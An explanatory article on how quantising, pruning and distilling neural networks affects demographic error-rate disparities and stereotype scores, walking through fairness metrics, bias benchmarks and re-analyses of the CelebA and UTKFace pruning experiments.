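# Does model compression change demographic disparities in AI outputs, and can it remove bias?

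## How models are compressed and how group disparities are measured

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it. Developers compress face-recognition systems to fit on a phone, and language models to fit in the memory of one graphics processor instead of several. Before replacing the original model with the compressed one, they usually check the compressed model's average accuracy. That check can miss a change that mostly affects one group. For example, a compressed face classifier might keep the same overall accuracy but make more errors on older women.

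Some researchers have suggested that compression might instead remove some of the prejudice that models learn from their training data. People tend to confuse two versions of this claim. The first is that ordinary compression, which aims only to save memory or time, reduces bias as a side effect. The second is that a compression method can reduce bias if its designers give it an explicit fairness objective. Evidence for one version is of little use in judging the other.

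In these experiments, "bias" in a classifier usually means a group disparity, which is a difference between demographic groups in error rate or output. In a language model, it can also mean a tendency to favour stereotypes.

### Weights and rounding

A neural network takes numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. The weights are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with every input. Computers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, takes up about 350 gigabytes. At four bits per weight, it would take up about 88 gigabytes.

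Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the method lays a grid of evenly spaced values over the range of the weights and moves every weight to a point on the grid. In the symmetric scheme that Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, describe, the distance between neighbouring points for N bits is

step = largest absolute value ÷ (2^(N−1) − 1)

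At 4 bits the divisor is 7, and the grid runs from minus seven to plus seven steps. If the weights are 0.83, −0.31 and 0.04, the largest is 0.83, so the step is 0.83/7, or about 0.119.

| Original weight | Size in 4-bit steps | Nearest whole step | Value after 4-bit rounding | Value after 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| −0.31 | −2.61 | −3 | −0.356 | −0.307 |
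| 0.04 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.039 |

The largest weight is unchanged, the middle one shifts by about 15%, and the smallest becomes zero, as does any weight smaller than half a step (here about 0.059). At 8 bits the divisor is 127, and the finer grid keeps all three weights within about 2% of their original values.

Losing one weight of 0.04 rarely matters, because a layer adds up thousands of products and many of the rounding errors cancel. But if some small weights matter mainly for unusual inputs, losing them could worsen the model's answers to those inputs while barely changing its average performance. Only experiments can show whether this affects some demographic groups more than others.

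Because the step depends on the largest value, a single outlier makes rounding coarser for every value that shares that step. Adding a weight of 8.3 to the three above increases the step tenfold, to about 1.19, so −0.31 and 0.04 both round to zero and 0.83 rounds to 1.19. Engineers limit the damage by giving each small block of weights, often 128 of them, its own step.

### Four ways to quantise

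Papers label a quantised model by the number of bits it uses for weights (W) and activations (A). W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, so only the weights are compressed. W8A8 means 8 bits for both.

Engineers can build the rounding into training, which takes extensive retraining, or apply it to a finished model. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, put the usual cost of this post-training quantisation at a few thousand data samples and a few hours of computation, which is why it dominates for large language models. Four post-training methods recur in the bias experiments:

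- Round-to-nearest does what the table above does, moving each weight to the closest grid point. It needs no data, and researchers use it as the baseline for cleverer methods.
- GPTQ rounds a layer's weights a column at a time and, after each rounding, adjusts the weights still waiting so that they offset the error. The adjustments aim to keep the layer's outputs on a small sample of inputs as close as possible to the original outputs.
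- AWQ, or activation-aware weight quantisation, rests on the observation that weights matter more when they multiply large activations. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the matching activations down by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged and shrinks the rounding error.
- SmoothQuant addresses the activations, a few of which can be about a hundred times larger than the rest and so stretch the grid. It divides the large ones by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by it, so that both sets of numbers become easy enough to round.

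AWQ's scaling trick reduces the error on the 0.04 weight that was rounded to zero. Doubling the weight to 0.08 makes it 0.67 steps, which rounds to one step, or 0.119. AWQ then halves the activation that the weight multiplies. This has the same effect as halving the weight, so the effective weight is 0.059 and the error is 0.019 instead of 0.04.

GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant all use a small sample of inputs, called the calibration data, but they rely on it to different degrees. In GPTQ, Frantar and colleagues choose the rounded weights Ŵ to minimise the squared error ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W holds the original weights and X the layer's inputs for the calibration sample. An input that is not in the sample does not affect this error. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) warn in *AWQ* that GPTQ may therefore fit the sample too closely and distort the model's behaviour on other inputs. Their own method takes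 only the average size of the activations in each channel from the data. Reliance on calibration data matters for fairness because the sample may contain very little text by or about a small group.

Some experiments only simulate quantisation. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) do this for settings that their software cannot run natively. The program rounds the numbers to the coarse grid, then converts them back and computes at full precision. This saves no memory, but the model's answers still reflect the rounding.

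### Pruning and distillation

Pruning deletes weights by setting them to zero. A common rule removes the weights closest to zero first, on the assumption that they contribute least. With a target of removing one third of the weights, this rule would delete 0.04 from the example above and leave 0.83 and −0.31 unchanged. Coarse rounding can also set 0.04 to zero, but it changes the remaining weights too. The share of weights removed is called the sparsity, and it can range from a few per cent to well over ninety.

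Setting scattered weights to zero saves little time on ordinary hardware, which takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Structured pruning therefore removes whole units, such as image filters or layers. Engineers often retrain a pruned network so that the remaining weights can partly compensate for the removed ones. This complicates experiments on bias, because a change in the model's errors may come from the pruning or the retraining.

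Distillation trains a new, smaller network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 for "smiling" and 0.2 for "not smiling", the student is trained to reproduce both numbers, whereas ordinary training on the label "smiling" would push it towards a probability of 1. The teacher's probabilities show that the photograph is a doubtful case, which the label alone does not. The training penalty is typically Σ p log(p/q), summed over the possible answers, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. It is zero when the two agree.

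A distilled model shares no weights with its teacher unless the designers copy some over at the start. It may also have fewer layers and be trained on different data. Comparing the two therefore measures the combined effect of several changes, whereas comparing a model with its rounded copy measures only the effect of reducing the precision of its numbers.

### Error rates and disparities

A yes/no classifier can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a "yes" where the truth is "no", and a false negative is a "no" where the truth is "yes". With FP, FN, TP and TN standing for the counts of false positives, false negatives, true positives and true negatives, *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) gives the standard rates:

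false positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN)

false negative rate = FN ÷ (FN + TP)

The denominator of the false positive rate includes only people for whom the right answer was "no", and the denominator of the false negative rate includes only those for whom it was "yes".

A hypothetical program screens job applicants as suitable or unsuitable. In group A, it rejects 20 of 200 suitable applicants and passes 30 of 300 unsuitable ones, so its false negative and false positive rates are both 10%. In group B, it rejects 10 of 50 suitable applicants, a false negative rate of 20%, and passes 5 of 100 unsuitable ones, a false positive rate of 5%. The program is 90% accurate in both groups, but it is twice as likely to reject a suitable applicant from group B as one from group A, and half as likely to pass an unsuitable one.

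Whether a false positive or a false negative does more harm depends on what a positive prediction leads to. In hiring, a false negative denies a qualified applicant a job. When police match faces against a list of suspects, a false positive is more dangerous because it can make an innocent person a suspect.

Researchers state a disparity as either a difference or a ratio. False negative rates of 20% and 10%, for example, differ by 10 percentage points and have a ratio of 2. When groups have equal rates, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. For more than two groups, a common measure is the highest group rate minus the lowest, which *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) uses. The ratio version divides the highest rate by the lowest. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes the weaknesses of both measures for face verification. The difference depends on the overall level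 of error, so a system that makes many mistakes can show a large gap even when the groups' error rates are close in relative terms. The ratio becomes unstable when the lowest rate approaches zero. Compression usually raises error rates for all groups, and the choice between difference and ratio can then reverse a finding.

Error rates for small groups are also sensitive to individual decisions. If group B has only 50 suitable applicants, changing the decision for one of them moves the group's false negative rate by two percentage points.

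### Tests for language models

Measuring a chatbot's false positive rate requires a task with right and wrong answers, so researchers use standard sets of test items. Four of these sets appear repeatedly in work on compression. The sample items below are invented.

StereoSet, which Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, collected from American crowdworkers, covers gender, profession, race and religion in about 17,000 items. An item might read "The librarian was rather ___", with the options "timid" (the stereotype), "rowdy" (its opposite) and "diagonal" (nonsense). In a second format the options are whole follow-up sentences. The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotypical option a higher probability than the opposite, and 50 is the ideal. A model that chooses at random also scores 50. For that reason Nadeem and colleagues report a language-modelling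 score as well, the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful option beats the nonsense, with an ideal of 100. They combine the two:

combined score = language-modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) ÷ 50

A perfect model gets 100, a random one 50, and one that always takes the stereotype gets 0.

Some later studies change this arrangement. Marcuzzi and colleagues drop the nonsense option and compare only the stereotypical sentence with its opposite. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, keep the nonsense option but invert the combined score, so that 0 is best. A model that starts choosing nonsense then scores as more biased, even if it favors stereotypes no more than before. Two papers that report "bias on StereoSet" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

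*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of sentences that apply the same description to different groups of people. A pair might be "The old man could not work the ticket machine" and "The young man could not work the ticket machine". The dataset has 1,508 pairs in nine categories, including race, age, disability and religion. Comparing the raw probabilities of the two sentences would be unfair because some names and group labels are more common in print. The test instead compares the probability of the shared words given the words that differ. In this example, it compares how likely the rest of the sentence is given "old" with how likely it is given "young". The score is again the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence has the higher probability, with an ideal of 50.

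Nangia and colleagues designed this scoring for masked language models, an older type that fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides. Researchers have since adapted it to models that write text from left to right. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes limits that apply to both types: the stereotypes are American, and short, isolated sentences cannot capture a bias that emerges over a longer passage.

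BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, consists of multiple-choice questions. An ambiguous item might read: "A retired teacher and a college student sat down at the new office laptops. Who needed help logging in?" The options are the teacher, the student and some form of "unknown", and only "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated version adds a sentence: "The student had forgotten the password, while the teacher was already typing." The correct answer is now the student, and a model that still names the teacher has followed a stereotype instead of the text. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has 325 templates that expand into 58,492 such questions. Each question also has a mirror image ("Who logged in without help?"), which distinguishes stereotyping from a tendency to name one group whatever the question.

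The disambiguated questions close a loophole. As *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) notes, a model that always answered "unknown" would appear unbiased without necessarily being so. Parrish and colleagues compute the scores as follows:

disambiguated score = 2 × (stereotypical answers ÷ all answers other than "unknown") − 1

ambiguous score = (1 − accuracy) × (the same expression, computed on the ambiguous questions)

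Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions, follows the stereotype on 30 and goes against it on 10. The expression gives 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5. Accuracy is 0.6, so the ambiguous score is (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. A score of zero means that stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers balance, but Parrish and colleagues caution against reading it as proof that a model is unbiased.

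DiscrimEval, introduced in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), tests language models' decisions about people. It has 70 scenarios, from loans to visas, in which "yes" always favours the person described. A question might read, "The applicant is a 40-year-old Hispanic woman who has run a food stall for six years without complaints. Should the council renew her permit?" Only the age, gender and race change between versions of a scenario. Combining nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gives 135 profiles per scenario, or 9,450 questions in total.

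The measure is the probability that the model assigns to "yes". Tamkin and colleagues convert it to log-odds and estimate how much each characteristic shifts the log-odds relative to a 60-year-old white man. A shift of +1 would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.73. Marcuzzi and colleagues more simply subtract the lowest group's average probability from the highest group's in each scenario, then average the differences across scenarios.

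In their standard forms, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and DiscrimEval are probability-based, meaning they use the probabilities the model assigns to text without having it write anything. Generated-text metrics judge what the model writes or chooses. The two kinds of metric can give different results, since the probability of "yes" may fall from 0.9 to 0.7 without changing the written answer. The same test can also be scored in different ways. For BBQ, Marcuzzi and colleagues have the model reason in writing and then extract its final choice, while Hua and colleagues take the option with the highest average probability per word-piece. Researchers who score written answers must also decide how to handle unusable ones, which badly compressed models sometimes produce, because dropping them changes which questions count toward the score.

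### Three questions about a compressed model

Papers on compression and fairness often fail to distinguish three questions: whether the compressed model is biased, whether compression changed the bias, and whether that change favours or harms a particular group.

Testing only the compressed model can establish whether it is biased, but not whether compression caused the bias, since the original may have been just as biased. For example, a stereotype score of 60 after quantisation is no evidence that quantisation increased bias if the score was also 60 before.

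To find out whether compression changed the bias, researchers must run the same test on the original and compressed models. For error rates, *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) provides a suitable measure for comparing two classifiers, which is the disparity in one minus the disparity in the other. Each disparity keeps its plus or minus sign, so the measure captures a change in which group is worse off. Suppose the original screening program rejects suitable applicants from group B 10 points more often than those from group A, and the compressed one rejects those from group A 10 points more often. The signed gap has changed by 20 points, although the absolute gap is 10 in both models.

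Each group's rates before and after compression are needed to tell which group gained or lost, because even a signed change in the gap doesn't show this. In the earlier example, the false negative rate was 10% in group A and 20% in group B. Suppose compression raises group A's rate to 16% and leaves group B's unchanged. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, so a paper could truthfully report that compression reduced the disparity. But nobody in group B is better off, and the program now rejects 32 suitable people from group A instead of 20.

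In language tests, too, an overall score can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues compare the original and compressed models' answers to each question and count the flips, or answers that changed. If 50 answers change from unbiased to stereotypical and 50 others change the opposite way, the overall score stays the same even though 100 answers have changed. If the first 50 mostly concern one religion and the other 50 another, compression has made the model stereotype followers of the first religion more and followers of the second less.

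## A hair-colour classifier pruned and quantised: the CelebA experiment

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), a team at Google, compressed an image classifier that decides whether the person in a photograph is blond, then counted its errors separately for men, women, younger people and older people. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, they concluded that compression "consistently amplifies the disparate treatment of underrepresented protected subgroups". Later researchers have treated this as a founding result, and at least two teams have reused the same photographs. The paper's error rates support its conclusion much better for age than for gender.

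### Earlier work on objects and handwriting

The experiment grew out of a study of everyday objects, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, in which Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked whether the small loss of accuracy from compression falls evenly on all the classes a network can recognise. They trained 30 networks for each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by a different amount from the average. Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 76.68% to 72.60%, and the change in 637 classes differed significantly from the average. The most aggressive quantisation they tried, to 8 bits, lowered overall accuracy by only 0.22 points, and the change in 119 classes differed significantly from the average.

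The second of those counts is less striking than it looks, because about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance at the study's 5% significance threshold. Merely halving the precision from 32 bits to 16 caused 58 to pass. Some of the affected images also had no clearly correct label. When 85 volunteers examined 1,230 photographs, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the images most sensitive to pruning, compared with 9% of the others.

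In *Prune Responsibly*, Paganini (2020) ran a larger study of 120,906 image classifiers. After allowing for each class's accuracy before pruning, Paganini found that classes with fewer training images or more complex images did worse in pruned networks. These were again classes of objects, letters and digits. The only comparison between groups of people used digits handwritten by two sets of government employees and one set of high-school students. Extreme pruning cut average accuracy from about 97% to 78%, and the three groups lost similar amounts. Losses differed between individual writers, and in one run accuracy on one person's digits fell from 100% to 47.7%.

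### The design

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues moved from objects to demographic groups using CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no labels, including "blond", "male" and "young". Hair colour was a convenient target because it correlates closely with gender in this dataset. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%.

The experiment used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, trained to label hair as "blond" or "not blond". The pruned versions lost their smallest weights in stages during training, until 30%, 50%, 70%, 90%, 95% or 99% were gone. There were 30 networks at each level, because two networks trained with identical settings still differ somewhat by chance. The error rates for each demographic group are averages over ten networks.

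They also applied two kinds of 8-bit quantisation to trained networks, without retraining. "Hybrid" quantisation stores the weights in 8 bits, while "fixed-point" quantisation restricts the whole computation to fixed-point numbers and uses the first 100 training images for calibration.

Overall accuracy barely changed. It was 94.73% for the original networks, 93.39% after 95% pruning and 94.65% after either kind of quantisation. A program that answered "not blond" to every photograph would score 86.7%, so the accuracy of a useful classifier can vary only within a fairly narrow range.

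Later papers cite this experiment for its result on false positives, which here are people wrongly classified as blond. At 95% pruning, the false positive rate rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women, relative to its value before pruning. Hooker and colleagues linked the difference to the scarcity of blond men in the training data, and argued that pruning preserves accuracy on common cases by reducing it on rare ones.

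### Images whose answers change

The group comparison needs a gender and age label for every photograph, and companies often have no such labels for their users. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a way to find the images most sensitive to compression without these labels. For each image, they compare the most common answer among the original networks with the most common answer among the compressed networks. If the two differ, the image is a compression-identified exemplar. This resembles a flip, except that a flip compares the answers of one model and its compressed copy.

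| Compression | Accuracy | Compression-identified exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.73% | – |
| 8-bit, hybrid | 94.65% | 404 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 94.65% | 414 |
| 30% pruning | 94.75% | 555 |
| 50% pruning | 94.81% | 638 |
| 70% pruning | 94.44% | 990 |
| 90% pruning | 94.07% | 3,229 |
| 95% pruning | 93.39% | 5,057 |
| 99% pruning | 90.98% | 8,754 |

At 50% pruning, the networks are slightly more accurate than the originals, but their majority answer differs for 638 images. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the pruned networks were trained separately and would have differed slightly from the originals even without pruning. The counts are useful for comparing compression levels, but they cannot be shares of the 19,962 test images, because networks that classify more than 90% of those images correctly could not disagree on 8,754 of them.

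Quantisation changed fewer answers than even the lightest pruning. It also saved more memory, because an 8-bit copy of a 32-bit network takes up a quarter of the space. Pruning 70% of the weights saves roughly as much, ignoring the memory needed to record which weights remain, but it changed more than twice as many answers as quantisation did. Eight bits is a mild form of quantisation, though, so the result may not hold at four. Hooker and colleagues broke down error rates by gender and age only for the pruned networks, so their evidence on group disparities doesn't cover quantisation.

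A majority vote can miss large shifts. Suppose 28 of 30 original networks call a person blond and only 16 of 30 compressed ones do. The majority is "blond" both times, so the image does not count as an exemplar, although 12 votes have changed. To catch such cases, Hooker and colleagues added a second measure that sums the absolute change in votes for each answer. Here it gives |28 − 16| + |2 − 14| = 24. An auditor can rank every image by this number and inspect the highest-ranked ones, such as the top 1%.

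They found that attributes rare in the training data were over-represented among the sensitive images. These images were also hard to classify, with accuracy of about 50% on the exemplars from 90% pruning. However, that figure partly follows from the definition, because when two majorities disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right.

### Relative increases and absolute gaps

To say that pruning amplified a bias, one has to show that the group with more errors fell further behind. A rise of 49.54% for men against 6.32% for women does not show this, because it leaves out where each group started. An appendix to the paper gives the actual rates before and after 95% pruning:

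| Measure | Men | Women | Gap before | Gap after | Relative rise, men | Relative rise, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.37% → 2.95% | 7.15% → 8.92% | 4.78 points | 5.97 points | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| False positives | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.39% | 3.19 points | 3.00 points | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| False negatives | 62.65% → 67.92% | 19.09% → 26.78% | 43.56 points | 41.14 points | 8.4% | 40.3% |

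Men's false positive rate rose by half, but from a very low starting point, so the increase was less than half a percentage point. Non-blond women were more likely than non-blond men to be classified as blond both before and after pruning, though the gap shrank slightly.

The pattern was reversed for false negatives, where the network fails to recognise a blond person. Men started far worse off, with nearly two thirds of blond men misclassified, but women's rate rose by more, both in percentage points and relative to its starting value. This gap therefore narrowed too, from 43.6 points to 41.1. Neither group benefited, since false positives and false negatives rose for both men and women.

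Pruning widened the gap in total error rate between women and men from 4.8 to 6.0 percentage points. But both rates rose by almost the same proportion, 24.5% and 24.7%, so the rate for women remained about three times the rate for men. The disparity therefore grew when measured as the difference between the rates, but hardly changed when measured as their ratio.

It may seem odd that two gaps can narrow while the gap in total errors widens. The explanation lies in how many people of each kind there are. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on classifiers that rely on misleading correlations, lists the number of CelebA test images in each group, which makes it possible to convert the rates into approximate numbers of mistakes:

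| Group | Test images | Errors before | Errors after 95% pruning | Added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 9,767 | 402 | 429 | 27 |
| Men, not blond | 7,535 | 70 | 105 | 35 |
| Women, blond | 2,480 | 473 | 664 | 191 |
| Men, blond | 180 | 113 | 122 | 9 |

In nearly three quarters of the added errors, the pruned networks no longer classify a blond woman as blond. About 20% of the women in the test set are blond, compared with only 2.3% of the men, so a rise in false negatives adds far more to the women's total error rate than to the men's. Labelling every man "not blond" would give an error rate of 2.33% for men, marginally better than the original networks' 2.37%. Despite the low error rate for men, the classifier has therefore learned very little about blond men.

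These figures also weaken the explanation that Hooker and colleagues gave for their headline result. The false positive rate for men counts only men who are not blond, who make up about 41% of the training images. Blond men, the rare group, are counted in the false negative rate, which rose less for men than for women. A shortage of blond men might still make a network's boundary between blond and not blond less reliable for all men, but the experiment does not test that. Compression may also have added few errors on blond men because the original networks already misclassified most of them.

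Little can be concluded from the narrowing of the two gaps either. The test set has 180 photographs of blond men, so each one accounts for 0.56 percentage points of the men's false negative rate, and averaging over ten networks does not enlarge that sample. The results suggest that 95% pruning made the classifier worse for both men and women, without consistently widening the gap between them.

### Older people

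The evidence that pruning amplifies disparities is stronger for age. People without the "young" label had higher error rates before pruning, and pruning widened the gap from 0.56 to 1.55 percentage points in total errors, from 0.59 to 1.65 in false positives, and from 3.12 to 4.56 in false negatives. The ratio between the two groups' error rates also rose on all three measures, though only slightly for false negatives.

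Age also accounts for most of the rise in men's false positives. Among younger men the rate went from 0.81% to 0.86%, while among older men it doubled, from 1.12% to 2.25%. One possible reason is that heavily pruned networks more often mistake grey hair for blond. Older men would then get many of the new false positives without their gender being the main cause. *Compress and Compare* (2024), which presents a visual tool for inspecting compressed models, includes people with silver hair among the difficult images on which pruned CelebA classifiers changed their answers.

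### Repeating the experiment

*Compress and Compare* repeats the hair-colour task with one network at each of seven pruning levels. At 99% pruning, errors rose by 145.5% for men and 64.9% for women, and by 96.5% for older people and 72.3% for younger ones. The paper treats both contrasts as signs that compression harms under-represented groups. But these are again relative increases. If applied, as an illustration, to the original error rates in Hooker and colleagues' experiment, they would add 3.4 percentage points for men and 4.6 for women. The increase for older people would be larger than for younger ones in both relative and percentage-point terms.

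Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) re-examined the question more thoroughly in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* and found less damage. They trained ResNet-18 on CelebA with five random starting points per setting and pruned up to 99.5% of the weights. In networks that predicted all 40 labels at once, pruning added little bias until 90% to 95% of the weights were gone. Networks that predicted a single label, including one for blond hair, were more biased to begin with, but pruning changed their bias very little.

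The networks trained by Iofinova and colleagues also kept their accuracy at sparsity levels where the earlier networks had lost some. The researchers credit longer training and a better pruning rule, which removes the smallest weights in the whole network instead of a fixed share from each layer. If they are right, the harm in the 2020 experiment came partly from the pruning method, not only from the amount pruned.

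The two studies measure bias differently, however. Iofinova and colleagues use bias amplification, which for this task is

bias amplification = share of women among people the network calls blond − share of women among people who are blond

A positive value means that the network exaggerates the link between being a woman and being blond. In the test set, 93.2% of blond people are women. The error rates from the 2020 experiment imply that women were 94.6% of the people the original networks classified as blond, an amplification of 1.4 percentage points. After 95% pruning, the share falls to 93.2%, so by this measure pruning removed the bias. The share fell because the pruned networks missed 191 more blond women and classified 35 more non-blond men as blond.

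## Why smaller groups can lose more accuracy: pruning on UTKFace

Hooker and colleagues argued that pruning protects accuracy on common cases by sacrificing it on rare ones, but their CelebA experiment could not show why. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022) proposed a mathematical explanation in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*. They derived an upper limit on how much a group's predictions can worsen when a network's weights change, and argued that this limit tends to be higher for small groups. They also pruned classifiers trained on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs labeled by age, gender and ethnicity, and reported that accuracy fell steeply for the smallest ethnic group. The derivation covers many kinds of compression, but an upper limit doesn't predict how much a group's predictions will actually worsen, and later experiments only partly match the theory.

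### A limit on the added loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the right answers. For a classifier, the loss on one photograph is usually −log(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.5 gives 0.69. A group's loss is the average over its photographs.

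Let J_a(θ) be the loss for group a when the network has weights θ, and let θ′ be the weights after compression. Tran and colleagues define the group's excess loss as

R(a) = J_a(θ′) − J_a(θ)

A positive value means that the predictions for group a got worse. To connect it with the weights, they use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point from its slope and curvature at that point. If d = θ′ − θ is the list of changes to the weights, then

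J_a(θ′) = J_a(θ) + d·g_a + ½ dᵀH_a d + remainder

Here g_a is the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how fast the group's loss rises as that weight increases. The term d·g_a multiplies each change by the matching slope and adds up the products. H_a is the Hessian, a table of how each slope changes as the weights change, and its term corrects for curvature. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of d, so it is negligible only for small changes. Subtracting J_a(θ) from both sides gives the excess loss:

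R(a) = d·g_a + ½ dᵀH_a d + remainder

The next step replaces both terms with their largest possible values. The size of a list of numbers, or its norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares, written ‖d‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d·g_a is at most ‖g_a‖ × ‖d‖, and it reaches that value only if compression moves the weights in exactly the direction in which the group's loss rises fastest. Similarly, dᵀH_a d is at most λ_a × ‖d‖², where λ_a is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The result is

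R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ × ‖d‖ + ½ λ_a × ‖d‖² + remainder

The weight change ‖d‖ is the same for every group, because all groups share one network. Any difference between their limits therefore comes from the gradient and the Hessian. The numbers below are illustrative and leave out the remainder:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient norm | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 10 |
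| Gradient term | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Hessian term | ½ × 2 × 0.25 = 0.25 | ½ × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25 |
| Limit on excess loss | 0.30 | 1.50 |

Heavier pruning raises both limits and widens the distance between them. With a weight change of 1, they would be 1.10 and 5.50.

### Group size, errors and the decision boundary

Tran and colleagues link the gradient to group size with a short proof for two groups. Training ideally stops where the gradient of the overall loss is zero. The overall gradient is the average of the two group gradients, weighted by group size, so the weighted group gradients must cancel. If group A has 600 photographs and group B has 100, B's gradient must be six times as large as A's and point in the opposite direction.

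The proof does not extend to three or more groups. Suppose three groups have 50, 30 and 20 photographs and gradients of 3, −5 and 0 along a single direction. The weighted sum is 150 − 150 + 0 = 0, as the proof requires, but the smallest group's gradient is zero. UTKFace has five ethnic groups, so the link between group size and gradient has only been observed there.

Gradients tended to be larger for the smaller ethnic groups, and an experiment supported a causal link between group size and gradient size. The researchers took one group at a time and repeated its photographs up to 20 times in the training data of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. Men initially had a larger gradient norm than women, although UTKFace contains similar numbers of both. With enough extra copies of the men's photographs, the order reversed. Repeating photographs from each of three age groups had the same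 effect.

The network's errors matter too. Each photograph contributes to the gradient in proportion to the difference between the predicted probability and the right answer, so a group that the network already classifies well tends to have a small gradient. For yes/no classifiers, Tran and colleagues also derive a limit on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue:

λ_a ≤ average over group a of [p(1 − p) × ‖∇s‖² + |p − y| × λ(∇²s)]

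Here p is the predicted probability of "yes", y is 1 or 0 for the true answer, and s is the raw score that the network converts into p, with gradient ∇s and Hessian ∇²s. Tran and colleagues use one symbol for both score and probability, but the derivation works only if the derivatives are those of the score. |p − y| is again the error. The factor p(1 − p) measures closeness to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one answer to the other. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

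A group with many photographs that the network classifies with low confidence can therefore have a higher limit than a group it classifies confidently. The formula does not include group size, which affects the limit only if the network has learned less about small groups and so places them nearer the boundary.

### Pruned face classifiers

In the main experiment, a ResNet-18 classified each person's ethnicity from a UTKFace photograph. White people made up about 42% of the data and the catch-all category "Others" about 7%, with Black, Asian and Indian people in between. Tran and colleagues removed the weights closest to zero and averaged the results over ten repetitions. They present the accuracies in charts, without numerical values. Accuracy for White people barely changed, and rose under heavy pruning. Accuracy for "Others" was much lower from the start and fell sharply. Before pruning,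 "Others" also had the larger gradients and Hessian eigenvalues, as the theory requires.

However, the experiment's design allows a simpler explanation. The groups are also the labels the network predicts, so accuracy for "Others" is the share of people in that group whom the network labels "Others". If a pruned network chooses the most common label, "White", more often, accuracy rises for White people and drops for everyone else. That would be a real failure, but it would be a failure on rare labels, and it might not occur when the network predicts something else about the same people.

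Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, provide a useful comparison, because they had UTKFace classifiers predict gender as well as ethnicity and measured accuracy on both training and test photographs. They used MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, removed 92.5% of its weights in stages with retraining, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after pruning:

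| Group | Ethnicity, training photographs | Ethnicity, test photographs | Gender, test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 99.8 → 96.8 | 90.6 → 86.3 | 94.2 → 90.5 |
| Black | 99.7 → 98.0 | 87.9 → 83.8 | 95.0 → 92.6 |
| Asian | 99.9 → 98.2 | 88.5 → 84.6 | 89.5 → 85.1 |
| Indian | 99.8 → 96.3 | 80.7 → 73.8 | 93.2 → 91.0 |
| Others | 99.5 → 69.4 | 29.2 → 28.5 | 89.5 → 87.3 |

Pruning lowered accuracy on the training photographs of "Others" by 30 percentage points, and by no more than four points for any other group. On new photographs, "Others" lost 0.7 points, less than any other group. The original network had evidently memorised the training photographs of "Others" without learning to recognise new ones, and pruning destroyed much of what it had memorised. It had little accuracy to lose on new photographs of "Others" because it already misclassified 71% of them before pruning.

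The gender results don't follow group size either. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points for both "Others" and Indian people, 3.7 for White people and 4.4 for Asian people. Pruning therefore doesn't always harm the smallest group most, even on the dataset used in the earlier experiment. These figures don't refute that experiment, which used a different network and pruning procedure.

The "Others" category also strongly affects the findings. When Hashemizadeh and colleagues left it out, ordinary pruning could produce ethnicity classifiers with little disparity. At 90% pruning, test accuracy was 86.7% without the category and 79.5% with it.

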